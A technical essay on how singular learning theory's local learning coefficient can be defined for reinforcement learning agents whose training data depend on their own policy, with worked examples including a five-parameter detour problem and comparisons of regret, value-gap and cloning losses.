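# Defining the local learning coefficient when training data depends on the policy

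## The learning coefficient, and the fixed loss and fixed data it assumes

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures how complex a trained model is at its learned parameter values. A low value means the model is simple, in that many different small changes to the parameters barely affect its performance. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s for models with partly redundant parameters. Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole class of models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the version for a single point in parameter space and estimated it for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

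Watanabe's theorems assume a fixed loss function and data from a fixed source. These assumptions suit a network learning to label photographs, but they fit a reinforcement learning agent badly, because its behaviour determines which data it sees next, and that behaviour changes as it learns.

### One loss and one source of data

A parametrised model is a family of probability distributions $p(y|x,w)$. Here $x$ is an input, $y$ an output, and $w$ a list of $d$ real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Suppose that a single distribution $q(x,y)$ generates the data. The population loss is the average, over that distribution, of the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the output:

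$$L(w) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\log p(y|x,w)\right].$$

We can't compute $L$ exactly because $q$ is unknown, so training uses the empirical loss $L_n(w)$, which is the same average taken over $n$ examples. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for regression and language modelling, both have this form. A parameter $w^*$ is a local minimum if no parameter in some small ball around it has a lower population loss. Inside that ball, the excess loss is $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$.

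Classical statistics deals with regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible. This matrix records how strongly the predictions respond to a small move in each direction of parameter space. A model that breaks either condition is singular. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models among the singular ones. A small example is a network with one weight in each of two layers, which predicts $w_1 w_2 x$ from the input $x$. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves the predictions unchanged, and if $w_1$ is zero, $w_2$ can take any value without affecting them.

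### Volume near a minimum

Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where the excess loss is below $\varepsilon$. This volume shrinks to zero along with $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ says how fast. As Lau and colleagues define it, $\lambda$ and a companion number $m$ are the unique values for which

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \varepsilon \to 0,$$

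with $c$ some positive constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is always a positive rational number. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, and when it equals 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume is simply proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$.

With one parameter $w$ in the interval from $-1$ to $1$ and excess loss $K(w) = w^2$, the excess loss is below $\varepsilon$ exactly when $|w| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses the same example.

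With $d$ parameters and $K(w) = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the set of near-optimal parameters is a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. For every regular model, $K$ has this form near a minimum after a change of coordinates, so the coefficient is half the number of parameters at every minimum and cannot be used to distinguish them.

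The third case is $K(w) = w_1^2 w_2^2$ on the square where both parameters lie between $-1$ and $1$. Up to a constant, this is the excess loss of the two-weight network above when the true output is pure noise around zero. The condition $K < \varepsilon$ becomes $|w_1 w_2| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, a cross-shaped region that hugs both axes. In one quadrant, $w_2$ is free to run over its whole range while $w_1 < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and beyond that it must stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/w_1$. Adding up the four quadrants,

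$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w_1}\,dw_1\right) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The last term dominates for small $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the near-optimal region fills about 0.8 per cent of the square. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ on the same square, it fills less than one part in a million.

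Counting the directions in which the loss curves would miss this. All second derivatives of $w_1^2 w_2^2$ vanish at the origin, so the count is zero even though the loss depends on the parameters. Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, uses a similar argument to motivate the volume exponent as the right generalisation of dimension, with $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters. (RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for $\lambda$.) The set of minima doesn't determine $\lambda$ either. The functions $w^2$ and $w^4$ both vanish only at zero, but $w^4 < \varepsilon$ allows $|w|$ up to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $w^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$, while $w^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on delayed generalisation in neural networks, makes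 the same point about losses that share a set of minima.

For harder functions, the general method is resolution of singularities, a theorem Hironaka proved in 1964. It supplies new coordinates $u$ in which $K$ becomes a single product $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the volume element gains a factor $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. The coefficient is the smallest of the ratios $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all the coordinate patches, and $m$ is the largest number of ratios in a single patch that equal this minimum. The function $w_1^2w_2^2$ is already such a product, and both its ratios are $1/2$, so its multiplicity is 2.

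*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) lists several shortcuts that often make it unnecessary to compute the resolution of singularities. If a loss is a sum of functions of separate parameters, their coefficients add, so a sum of $d$ squares, one per parameter, has coefficient $d/2$. If it is a product of functions of separate parameters, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. If one excess loss is at most a constant times another, its coefficient is at most the other's, because its near-optimal set is at least as large, up to a constant factor. Two excess losses that stay within constant factors of each other near $w^*$ therefore have the same $\lambda$.

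$\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter region when the tolerance halves. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change $\lambda$. Such a change stretches volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which alters $c$ but not the exponent $\lambda$. Curvature-based measures of flatness lack this property, since rescaling a network's layers can change them without changing what the network computes.

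The data distribution does change $\lambda$. Consider a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ when the true output is again noise around zero. If both inputs vary independently, the excess loss is a sum of two squares and $\lambda = 1$. If the data source only produces $x_2 = 0$, the loss does not depend on $w_2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, even though the network and its weights are the same.

### The free energy formula

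The volume exponent earns its place in statistics through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over parameters and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data, $\exp(-nL_n(w))$. The total weight that a region $B$ around $w^*$ receives is the integral of this product over $B$, and the free energy $F_n(B)$ is minus the logarithm of that weight. Low free energy means that the posterior, the learner's updated distribution, puts much of its mass there. Watanabe's formula gives its growth with the number of samples:

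$$F_n(B) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_P(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded in probability. Watanabe proved the result in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), and later papers often cite section 6.3 of his textbook *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* for it. The version for a neighbourhood of one point is due to Lau and colleagues, who also turn the formula round to estimate $\lambda$ by sampling.

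We can link volume to free energy by ignoring sampling noise and using $L$ in place of $L_n$. Factoring $\exp(-nL(w^*))$ out of the integral leaves $\int_B \exp(-nK(w))\,dw$, since a smooth positive prior affects only the constant. Parameters with excess loss well above $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, so the integral is about $V(1/n)$, up to a constant, which is $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Its negative logarithm is the complexity part of the free energy formula. For example, when $K(w) = w^2$, the integral is $\sqrt{\pi/n}$ up to a negligible tail, and its negative logarithm is $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant.

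The term $nL_n(w^*)$ measures fit and grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity penalty $\lambda\log n$ grows far more slowly. So a simple region with a slightly worse loss can hold most of the posterior when data are scarce, until a more complex region that fits better replaces it as $n$ grows. For example, if the better-fitting region has a loss lower by 0.001 and a coefficient higher by 5, then, ignoring noise and the smaller terms, the two regions balance when $n/\log n = 5000$, at roughly 54,500 samples. Watanabe's 2024 review describes these jumps of the posterior between neighbourhoods as phase transitions. In a regular model $\lambda = d/2$ everywhere, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, with its penalty of $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$.

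How much this formula tells us about real networks is disputed. It describes the limit of infinite data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the formula's bounded remainder has no explicit control at any finite $n$, and aims to provide bounds that do. A LessWrong post, *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, disputes the common claims that practical models are singular in the infinite-data limit and that the singularity's coefficient controls their free energy, though it grants that the error does not affect the theory's empirical results.

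The learning coefficient defined in the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$ can differ from an estimate based on finite data. For the one-parameter loss $K(w) = 10^{-8}w^2 + w^4$, the limit gives $\lambda = 1/2$ because the quadratic term dominates near $w = 0$. But it dominates only for tolerances below about $10^{-16}$, and at every scale that a feasible dataset could probe, the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The estimate would therefore be near $1/4$, and for most purposes that would be the more useful number.

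The learning coefficient also comes from the theory of Bayesian inference, whereas networks are trained by gradient descent. Levine treats it as an open question whether the volume picture predicts which solution gradient descent finds. Lau and colleagues expect the coefficient to be a useful geometric measure outside the Bayesian setting, but say that nobody knows whether it is still connected to generalisation there.

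### What the theory assumes

The definition and the formula rely on different assumptions, and the difference matters once the data depend on the model. The standard setting has five assumptions.

1. The samples are independent and all come from one distribution $q$. Text can satisfy this too: *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) treats a context together with its continuation as one sample, and draws such pairs independently.
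2. The loss is a negative log-likelihood, so that $\exp(-nL_n(w))$ is the probability of the observed outputs under the model and the posterior follows from Bayes' rule.
3. The population loss is an analytic function of $w$ (near each point it equals a convergent power series) on a compact, that is closed and bounded, parameter space.
4. The point $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss, with a ball small enough to contain no more degenerate minimum at the same height and a prior that is positive at $w^*$.
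5. Relative finite variance holds: near the minimum, the variance of the per-sample excess loss is at most a constant times its mean.

The volume definition needs items 3 and 4. A fixed data distribution matters to this definition only because averaging over it gives a single function of $w$. Watanabe's 2024 review states that the excess loss and the prior together determine $\lambda$, so any analytic function with a local minimum has a coefficient, whether or not it came from data.

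The free energy formula introduces items 1, 2 and 5 because it concerns the random function $L_n$. Item 2 is the easiest to relax. A generalised posterior, or Gibbs posterior, replaces the log-likelihood in the exponent of Bayes' rule with an arbitrary empirical loss. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* extends the theory to such posteriors, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for rewards.

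Item 5 is the least familiar. Let $f$ be the log-probability that $w^*$ assigns to a sample minus the log-probability that $w$ assigns to it. The mean of $f$ is the excess loss $K(w)$, and the condition in Watanabe's 2012 paper is that $\mathbb{E}[f] \ge c\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ for some constant $c > 0$. Under this condition, the sum of $f$ over $n$ samples has mean $nK(w)$ and a standard deviation of at most a constant times $\sqrt{nK(w)}$. In the region that matters, where $K$ is about $1/n$, both are of order one, so the noise is too small to affect a term that grows like $\log n$.

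When the model can represent $q$ exactly, the condition follows from item 2. If $w^*$ reproduces $q$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{-f}] = 1$, because the average is the total probability under $w$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[f + e^{-f} - 1]$, and for small $f$ the bracketed expression is close to $f^2/2$, so the mean is about half the second moment. A loss that is not a log-likelihood has no such identity. Regular models also satisfy the condition, but Watanabe warns that it fails in general when a model is singular and cannot represent $q$. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the assumption is reasonable for networks trained on real data.

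When the variance condition fails, sampling noise can outweigh the learning coefficient's term in the free energy. Suppose the data are points in a plane, scattered symmetrically about the origin with unit variance, and the model is a bell curve of the same width whose centre must lie at distance $1+s^2$ from the origin, in any direction $\theta$. The best centre is the origin, which the model cannot reach. Every direction is equally good on average, the excess loss is about $s^2$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. But a finite sample is never perfectly symmetric. With a million points, turning $\theta$ by a tenth of a radian typically shifts the total log-likelihood by about 100, whereas $\tfrac12\log n$ is about 7. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, study the case where several different distributions are equally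 good, and find an extra term in the free energy proportional to $-\sqrt{n}$, which outweighs $\lambda\log n$. Replacing $L_n$ with $L$ removes the problem, and Elliott and colleagues note that the noise-free analogue of their own formula holds at every local minimum without the variance condition.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards for what it does, whereas supervised learning uses examples of correct output. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and chooses an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The policy $\pi_w(a|o)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after an observation $o$. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with parameters $w$ computes the policy. One run of the policy is a trajectory, or rollout, and its return is the sum of its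 rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the experiments of Elliott and colleagues, a simulated mouse moves one step at a time in four directions around a walled grid of 121 open cells. It earns a reward of 1 on reaching a piece of cheese, so discounting favours short routes. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is a complete response that a grader scores.

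Reinforcement learning aims to maximise the expected return $R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_w}[r(\tau)]$, where $r(\tau)$ is the return of a trajectory $\tau$ and $q_w$ is the distribution of trajectories that the policy and the environment produce together. Regret is the best achievable expected return minus $R(w)$. In on-policy training, the current policy generates a batch of rollouts, the algorithm adjusts $w$ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely, and the new policy generates the next batch. Off-policy methods also reuse rollouts from earlier policies. The policy that generated a given rollout is called the behaviour policy. The supervised loss $L(w)$ averages a score that depends on $w$ over a fixed distribution $q$, whereas $R(w)$ averages a return that doesn't depend on $w$ over a distribution $q_w$ that does.

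## What fails when a policy generates its own training data

Supervised training has four parts: an objective, which is a function of the parameters; a distribution that supplies the samples; a loss for each sample; and a rule for updating the parameters. The objective is the average loss over the sampling distribution, and each update is a small step down the gradient of the loss on a few samples. The parts are so closely related that people rarely distinguish them. On-policy reinforcement learning also has all four parts, but they are no longer related in this way, and only some of Watanabe's results still hold.

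### Expected return is still a fixed function

Suppose the environment and the reward stay the same throughout training. The expected return is a sum over trajectories, $R(w) = \sum_\tau q_w(\tau)\,r(\tau)$. Each $w$ has one value of $R$, regardless of which policy collected the data or in what order. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, the sum is a polynomial in the action probabilities, so $R$ is analytic wherever the network's outputs are. Networks with GELU or sigmoid units have analytic outputs, but strictly speaking the gridworld network of Elliott and colleagues does not, because it uses ReLU units. When $R$ is analytic, regret has a volume exponent at each of its local minima, and Elliott and colleagues define the LLC of a reinforcement learning agent as this exponent.

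At an optimal policy in the cheese gridworld, the exponent $\lambda$ is the same for all discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, and for all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that the cheese appears at random rather than in the top-left corner. Elliott and colleagues observe that the optimal policies are the same across these settings, and so they consider it reasonable to estimate a model's LLC under settings other than its training settings. Sharing minima is not enough to guarantee the same $\lambda$, since $w^2$ and $w^4$ are both minimized at 0 but have different exponents. Here the exponents match because of how regret is built from trajectories. A trajectory's shortfall is the best possible return from its starting position minus the return it earned. The grid has finitely many trajectories, and none has a negative shortfall. Changing either setting multiplies each trajectory's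 contribution to regret by some positive constant, so the old and new regrets stay within constant factors of each other and have the same $\lambda$. This argument fails at a suboptimal plateau, where the excess regret can contain negative terms.

### The likelihood disappears

During training, the data no longer come from a single source $q$. Elliott and colleagues describe the data as pairs $(w_i, \tau_i)$, where $w_i$ denotes the parameters that generated the trajectory $\tau_i$. Trajectories from different stages of training therefore have different distributions. They treat the sequence of parameters as given, which makes the trajectories independent. In a real training run, each $w_i$ depends on the earlier trajectories, so this independence is an idealisation.

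Researchers in data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, face the same problem. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that existing attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, whereas in online reinforcement learning a record changes the policy and, through it, all later records. They warn that ignoring the effect on later records produces errors that may compound exponentially over training rounds. They therefore analyse one round at a time of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that collects a batch of rollouts and makes several passes over it before collecting the next. The data are fixed within a round, but the analysis does not cover how a record affects later rounds.

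The loss of the likelihood is more serious. In supervised learning, every candidate $w$ assigns a probability to the observed labels, so we can score all candidates on one dataset. A rollout's return does not depend on which candidate we want to score. Elliott and colleagues borrow a convention from control theory and treat $e^{-g(\tau)}$ as a likelihood, where $g(\tau)$ is the trajectory's cost. For $n$ rollouts from a policy $w_0$, the product of these factors gives a likelihood only for $w_0$, but Bayes' rule needs one for every $w$. There is therefore no posterior for a free energy formula to describe. Elliott and colleagues restore a posterior by multiplying each cost by an importance weight, and prove a free energy formula for it under extra conditions.

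### A loss with two arguments

It helps to write the loss with separate places for the candidate and for the source of the data:

$$L(w; w') = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q_{w'}}\left[\ell(\tau; w)\right].$$

Here $w$ is the candidate, $w'$ is the behaviour policy, and $\ell$ is the per-sample loss. In supervised learning, $w'$ has no effect. In on-policy training, each update moves the candidate along $-\nabla_w L(w;w')$, evaluated at $w'=w$.

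The learning coefficient is defined for a function of $w$ alone, and there are two ways to get such a function from $L(w;w')$. We can fix $w'$ and let $w$ vary, which gives a slice, or we can set $w'=w$, which gives the diagonal function $w \mapsto L(w;w)$. The derivative of the diagonal function has one term from changing the candidate and another from changing the data, but the update uses only the first.

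The loss $\ell(\tau;w) = -r(\tau)\log q_w(\tau)$ illustrates the difference. On the diagonal, its gradient with respect to the candidate is $-\nabla R(w)$, the identity behind REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. But its value there is $-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_w}[r(\tau)\log q_w(\tau)]$, which is not regret. An agent can therefore descend regret while its training code reports a different quantity as the loss, and a learning coefficient computed from the reported loss may differ from that of regret.

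### Optimal points and stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictors that influence what they predict, as a traffic forecast does when drivers respond to it. Its decoupled risk is the two-argument loss with the data-generating parameters written first. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises the diagonal function $L(w;w)$. A model $w^*$ is performatively stable if it minimises $L(w;w^*)$ over $w$, the loss on the data it generates. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a stable predictor's optimality cannot be refuted using the data it induces. Optimality and stability coincide when the data distribution doesn't respond to the model, but in general they differ.

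For example, suppose a firm buys $\theta$ units of advertising at a cost of $\theta^2/2$ and earns $1+\theta'/4$ per unit on average, where $\theta'$ is the amount it bought previously. The loss is $L(\theta;\theta') = \theta^2/2 - \theta(1+\theta'/4)$. If the firm takes current earnings per unit as given and repeatedly re-optimises, it settles at $\theta = 4/3$, with an expected profit of about 0.89. If it allows for the effect of its own advertising, it chooses $\theta = 2$ and expects a profit of 1. The slice $L(\theta;4/3)$ has a minimum at $\theta = 4/3$ and therefore a learning coefficient there. The diagonal function $L(\theta;\theta)$ still slopes downwards at $4/3$, so its learning coefficient there is undefined.

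### When the objective itself moves

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns environments that respond to the policy. A policy $\pi$ induces a decision problem $M(\pi)$, and $\pi$ is stable if it is optimal in $M(\pi)$. The gradient version of stability holds the environment at $M(\pi)$ and requires the gradient of the value with respect to the candidate policy to be zero at $\pi$. Training that differentiates only through the candidate policy stops at such points. If the map from policies to environments never changes, the value of $\pi$ in $M(\pi)$ is still a fixed function of $\pi$, although training need not find its maximum.

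The failure is worse when the objective depends on the history of training. If a developer changes the mix of tasks as the agent improves, or retrains the reward model on new human ratings, the same policy has different expected returns at different times. There is then a sequence of functions $R_t$, each with its own optima. Importance weights can correct for data from an old policy, but they cannot turn this sequence into one function. Right after the reward changes, the current parameters are usually not a local optimum of the new $R_t$. If an estimate of $\lambda$ rises over such a run, the cause may be a more complex policy or the change in $R_t$.

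Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, is an extreme case. In a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a policy playing an exact copy of itself has an expected return of zero, however skilled it is. The diagonal function is therefore constant. Its near-optimal volume never shrinks, so its volume exponent is zero everywhere. Fixing an opponent gives a useful function, but the coefficient then depends on the opponent.

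### Are policy gradient updates gradients?

Even with a fixed environment, the usual update may not follow the gradient of expected return. The policy gradient theorem gives that gradient as

$$\nabla R(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\, Q_w(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t|s_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q_w(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return from step $t$ onwards, discounted from that step. Most implementations keep the discounting inside $Q_w$ but drop the outer factor $\gamma^t$. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the expected on-policy update without this factor need not be the gradient of any function.

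The update can be written as $\sum_s d_w(s)\,\nabla V_w(s)$, where $V_w(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and the weight $d_w(s)$ depends on how often the policy visits $s$. This expression contains the derivative of $V_w$ but not that of $d_w$. If the update were the gradient of some function, its matrix of derivatives would be symmetric, because mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. This symmetry can fail when the visiting frequencies change with $w$.

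Their counterexample has two decisions. The agent continues from the first state with probability $\sigma(w_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state, it earns a reward of 1 with probability $\sigma(w_2)$. The update's two components are $\gamma\sigma'(w_1)\sigma(w_2)$ and $\sigma(w_1)\sigma'(w_2)$, and their cross-derivatives differ by $(1-\gamma)\sigma'(w_1)\sigma'(w_2)$. This difference is positive at every parameter value when $\gamma<1$, so no function has this update as its gradient, even on a small region of parameter space.

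The discrepancy in this example is small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Its integral over the whole parameter plane is $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, in a task with returns between 0 and 1. The discrepancy can be larger in longer episodes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the true gradient weights an action at step 500 less than one per cent as much as the first action, while the usual update weights them equally.

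Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls the probability $p$ of the same action in every state, and $\gamma=0$. The first state's contribution to the update raises $p$ with strength $2p(1-p)$, the second's lowers it with strength $4p(1-p)$, and the remaining states have no effect. So $p$ falls towards zero, even though $p=1$ would maximise both the discounted and the undiscounted return. They chose $\gamma=0$ for simplicity, and say that long tasks give similar examples with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or higher.

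The usual update is the true gradient of the undiscounted return at $\gamma=1$, and it is also a true gradient in some tasks with $\gamma<1$, such as those with one-step episodes. The theorem does not cover updates that reuse old data, add an entropy bonus or rescale the gradient. It also does not cover the objective that PPO optimises within a batch, which has a gradient because the batch is fixed. Nota and Thomas found that all eight popular algorithms they reviewed omit the outer factor, while only one of the eight papers mentions it. They add that these methods work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear.

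*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. That return is a fixed function, but because the approximation is biased, training need not stop at one of its local optima.

Elliott and colleagues' training rule for their gridworld also lacks the outer factor, although the regret they study is discounted from the start of the episode. The mismatch is harmless at an optimal policy, because every state the policy visits already has its highest possible value, so $\nabla V_w$ vanishes there. At an intermediate plateau, the update can be zero where the gradient of discounted regret is not. With $\gamma=0.98$, the true gradient weights an action at step 20 about two-thirds as much as the first, so the mismatch is moderate. Still, the definition of $\lambda$ requires a local minimum of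 regret, and slow progress on a plateau does not by itself establish that the plateau is one.

### The detour problem

A small decision problem lets us compare different losses by hand. The agent has five parameters: a number $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, and a four-component vector $v$ of length at most 1. In the start state, it takes a detour to a second state with probability $u^2$ and otherwise stops. In the second state, it makes an error with probability $|v|^2$. The return is 0 after an error and 1 otherwise. There is no discounting, so the usual expected update is a true gradient.

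The expected return is

$$R(u,v) = (1-u^2) + u^2\left(1-|v|^2\right) = 1 - u^2|v|^2.$$

The best achievable return is 1, so the regret is $G(u,v) = u^2|v|^2$. It is zero if the agent never takes the detour or never makes an error there.

At the origin, $G$ is a product of two factors that share no parameters, so its learning coefficient is the smaller of the factors' coefficients. The factor $u^2$ has coefficient $1/2$, and $|v|^2$, a sum of four squares, has coefficient $4/2 = 2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

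The volume calculation gives the same answer. For a fixed $v$, regret is below $\varepsilon$ when $|u| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}/|v|$, an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/|v|$, unless $|v|$ is so small that every $u$ qualifies. Integrating over the four-dimensional unit ball gives

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\int_{|v|\le 1}\frac{dv}{|v|} = \frac{4\pi^2}{3}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

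The integral is finite, so no logarithm appears and the multiplicity is 1. Very small values of $|v|$ affect the volume only at order $\varepsilon^2$.

Almost all the near-optimal volume comes from policies that rarely take the detour. These policies can have nearly any $v$ without losing much return, so the four parameters that govern behaviour in the second state add nothing to $\lambda$ at the origin. If the agent takes the detour regularly and never makes an error there, these parameters matter, and the coefficient of regret is 2.

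### Four tests for a definition

A proposed learning coefficient for a trained policy should meet four requirements.

1. It must belong to a fixed function of $w$. The definition has to specify the reward, the start states and the discount factor, together with any opponent or behaviour policy that the function depends on. In the detour problem, regret is such a function.
2. The trained parameters $w^*$ must be a local minimum of that function. The detour problem allows $u=0$, so the agent can rule out the detour entirely. A network with a softmax output gives every action a positive probability. If the best policy never takes some action, such a network can keep improving as its outputs grow, without reaching a minimum at any finite $w$.
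3. A theorem must link $\lambda$ to a posterior over parameters, under conditions that the problem satisfies. Without one, $\lambda$ still measures volume, but there is no basis for claiming that a Bayesian learner with $n$ rollouts prefers policies with low $\lambda$.
4. There must be a workable way to estimate it. In the detour problem, an agent with $u=0.01$ takes the detour about once in 10,000 rollouts, so a batch of 1,000 will usually contain no information about $v$.

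## Freezing the rollouts, and the surrogate losses built on them

The easiest way to get a fixed function from the two-argument loss $L(w;w')$ is to take a slice by holding $w'$ fixed. A researcher collects and stores rollouts from one behaviour policy $w'$, then varies only the candidate $w$, which never has to act in the environment. The slice meets the first requirement by construction. Whether its learning coefficient is related to that of regret depends on which policy recorded the rollouts and what the researcher averages over them. The detour problem illustrates this dependence. In it, the agent takes a detour with probability $u^2$ and then makes an error with probability $|v|^2$, so regret is $u^2|v|^2$ and its coefficient at the origin is $1/2$.

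### Three losses on stored rollouts

The crudest loss averages the shortfalls $g(\tau_i)$ of the recorded rollouts. Elliott and colleagues point out that this average estimates the regret of the policies that generated the rollouts. It doesn't depend on the candidate policy, so the loss is constant in $w$. Every parameter is therefore within any tolerance of the minimum, and $\lambda = 0$ everywhere in every problem.

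The value-gap loss brings the candidate back in. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards, and let $V^*(s)$ be the largest of these values. The candidate's gap at $s$ is

$$\Delta_w(s) = \sum_a \pi_w(a|s)\left[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\right],$$

the expected cost of letting the candidate choose one action before an optimal player takes over. Write $d_{w'}(s)$ for the expected number of visits to $s$ in a rollout of the behaviour policy. The value-gap loss is $\sum_s d_{w'}(s)\,\Delta_w(s)$. Regret is the same sum with the candidate's own visits, $\sum_s d_w(s)\,\Delta_w(s)$, because the costs of single decisions add up along a rollout. Freezing therefore replaces one factor in each term by a constant.

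In the detour problem, the gap in the start state is zero, since an optimal player earns 1 after either action. In the second state it is $|v|^2$. Regret multiplies this gap by the visiting probability $u^2$, while the frozen loss multiplies it by the recorded probability $u_0^2$. If the recordings come from the optimal agent at the origin, $u_0 = 0$ and the loss is zero for every candidate, so $\lambda = 0$. If they come from an exploring policy with $u_0 \neq 0$, the loss is $u_0^2|v|^2$, a sum of four squares, and $\lambda = 2$. This loss does not depend on $u$, because the recorded data fixes how often the second state appears. The coefficient for the same agent and environment therefore depends on which policy recorded the data, and neither value equals the $1/2$ of regret.

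The size of $u_0$ does not affect the exponent, but it sets the scale at which the exponent becomes detectable. With $u_0 = 0.01$, the loss never exceeds $10^{-4}$, so the loss landscape is effectively flat for a learner with far fewer than 10,000 rollouts.

One way to repair the loss is to let the candidate play on to the end, which replaces $\Delta_w(s)$ with $V^*(s) - V_w(s)$. In the start state, this difference is the regret. Computing it requires new rollouts or a model of the environment, because it depends on how the candidate behaves in states that nobody recorded.

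The cloning loss ignores returns altogether. It measures how well a candidate reproduces the trained agent's action probabilities in the states that the trained agent visits:

$$L_{\text{clone}}(w) = \sum_s d_{w^*}(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{w^*}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot|s)\right).$$

Fitting the model to the trained agent's actions on frozen rollouts is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's and the model's action distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so the trained parameters are always a global minimum, however badly the policy performs. The model can represent the trained agent exactly, so relative finite variance follows from the identity for log-likelihoods, and Watanabe's free energy formula applies whenever the model is analytic.

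At the origin of the detour problem, the agent visits only the start state, where the divergence is $-\log(1-u^2)$, or about $u^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the researcher also scores the second state, the loss gains a term of about $|v|^2$. This makes five squares in all, so $\lambda = 5/2$.

The first value equals the regret coefficient, but the two coefficients differ at other policies. For an agent that takes the detour half the time and never errs there, regret has coefficient 2, because how often a flawless agent takes the detour does not affect its regret. Cloning has coefficient $5/2$, because a copy must also match the detour probability. An agent that detours half the time and errs half the time is not at a local minimum of regret, so it has no regret coefficient. Its cloning coefficient is 1, with one half from each of the two probabilities that the recordings determine.

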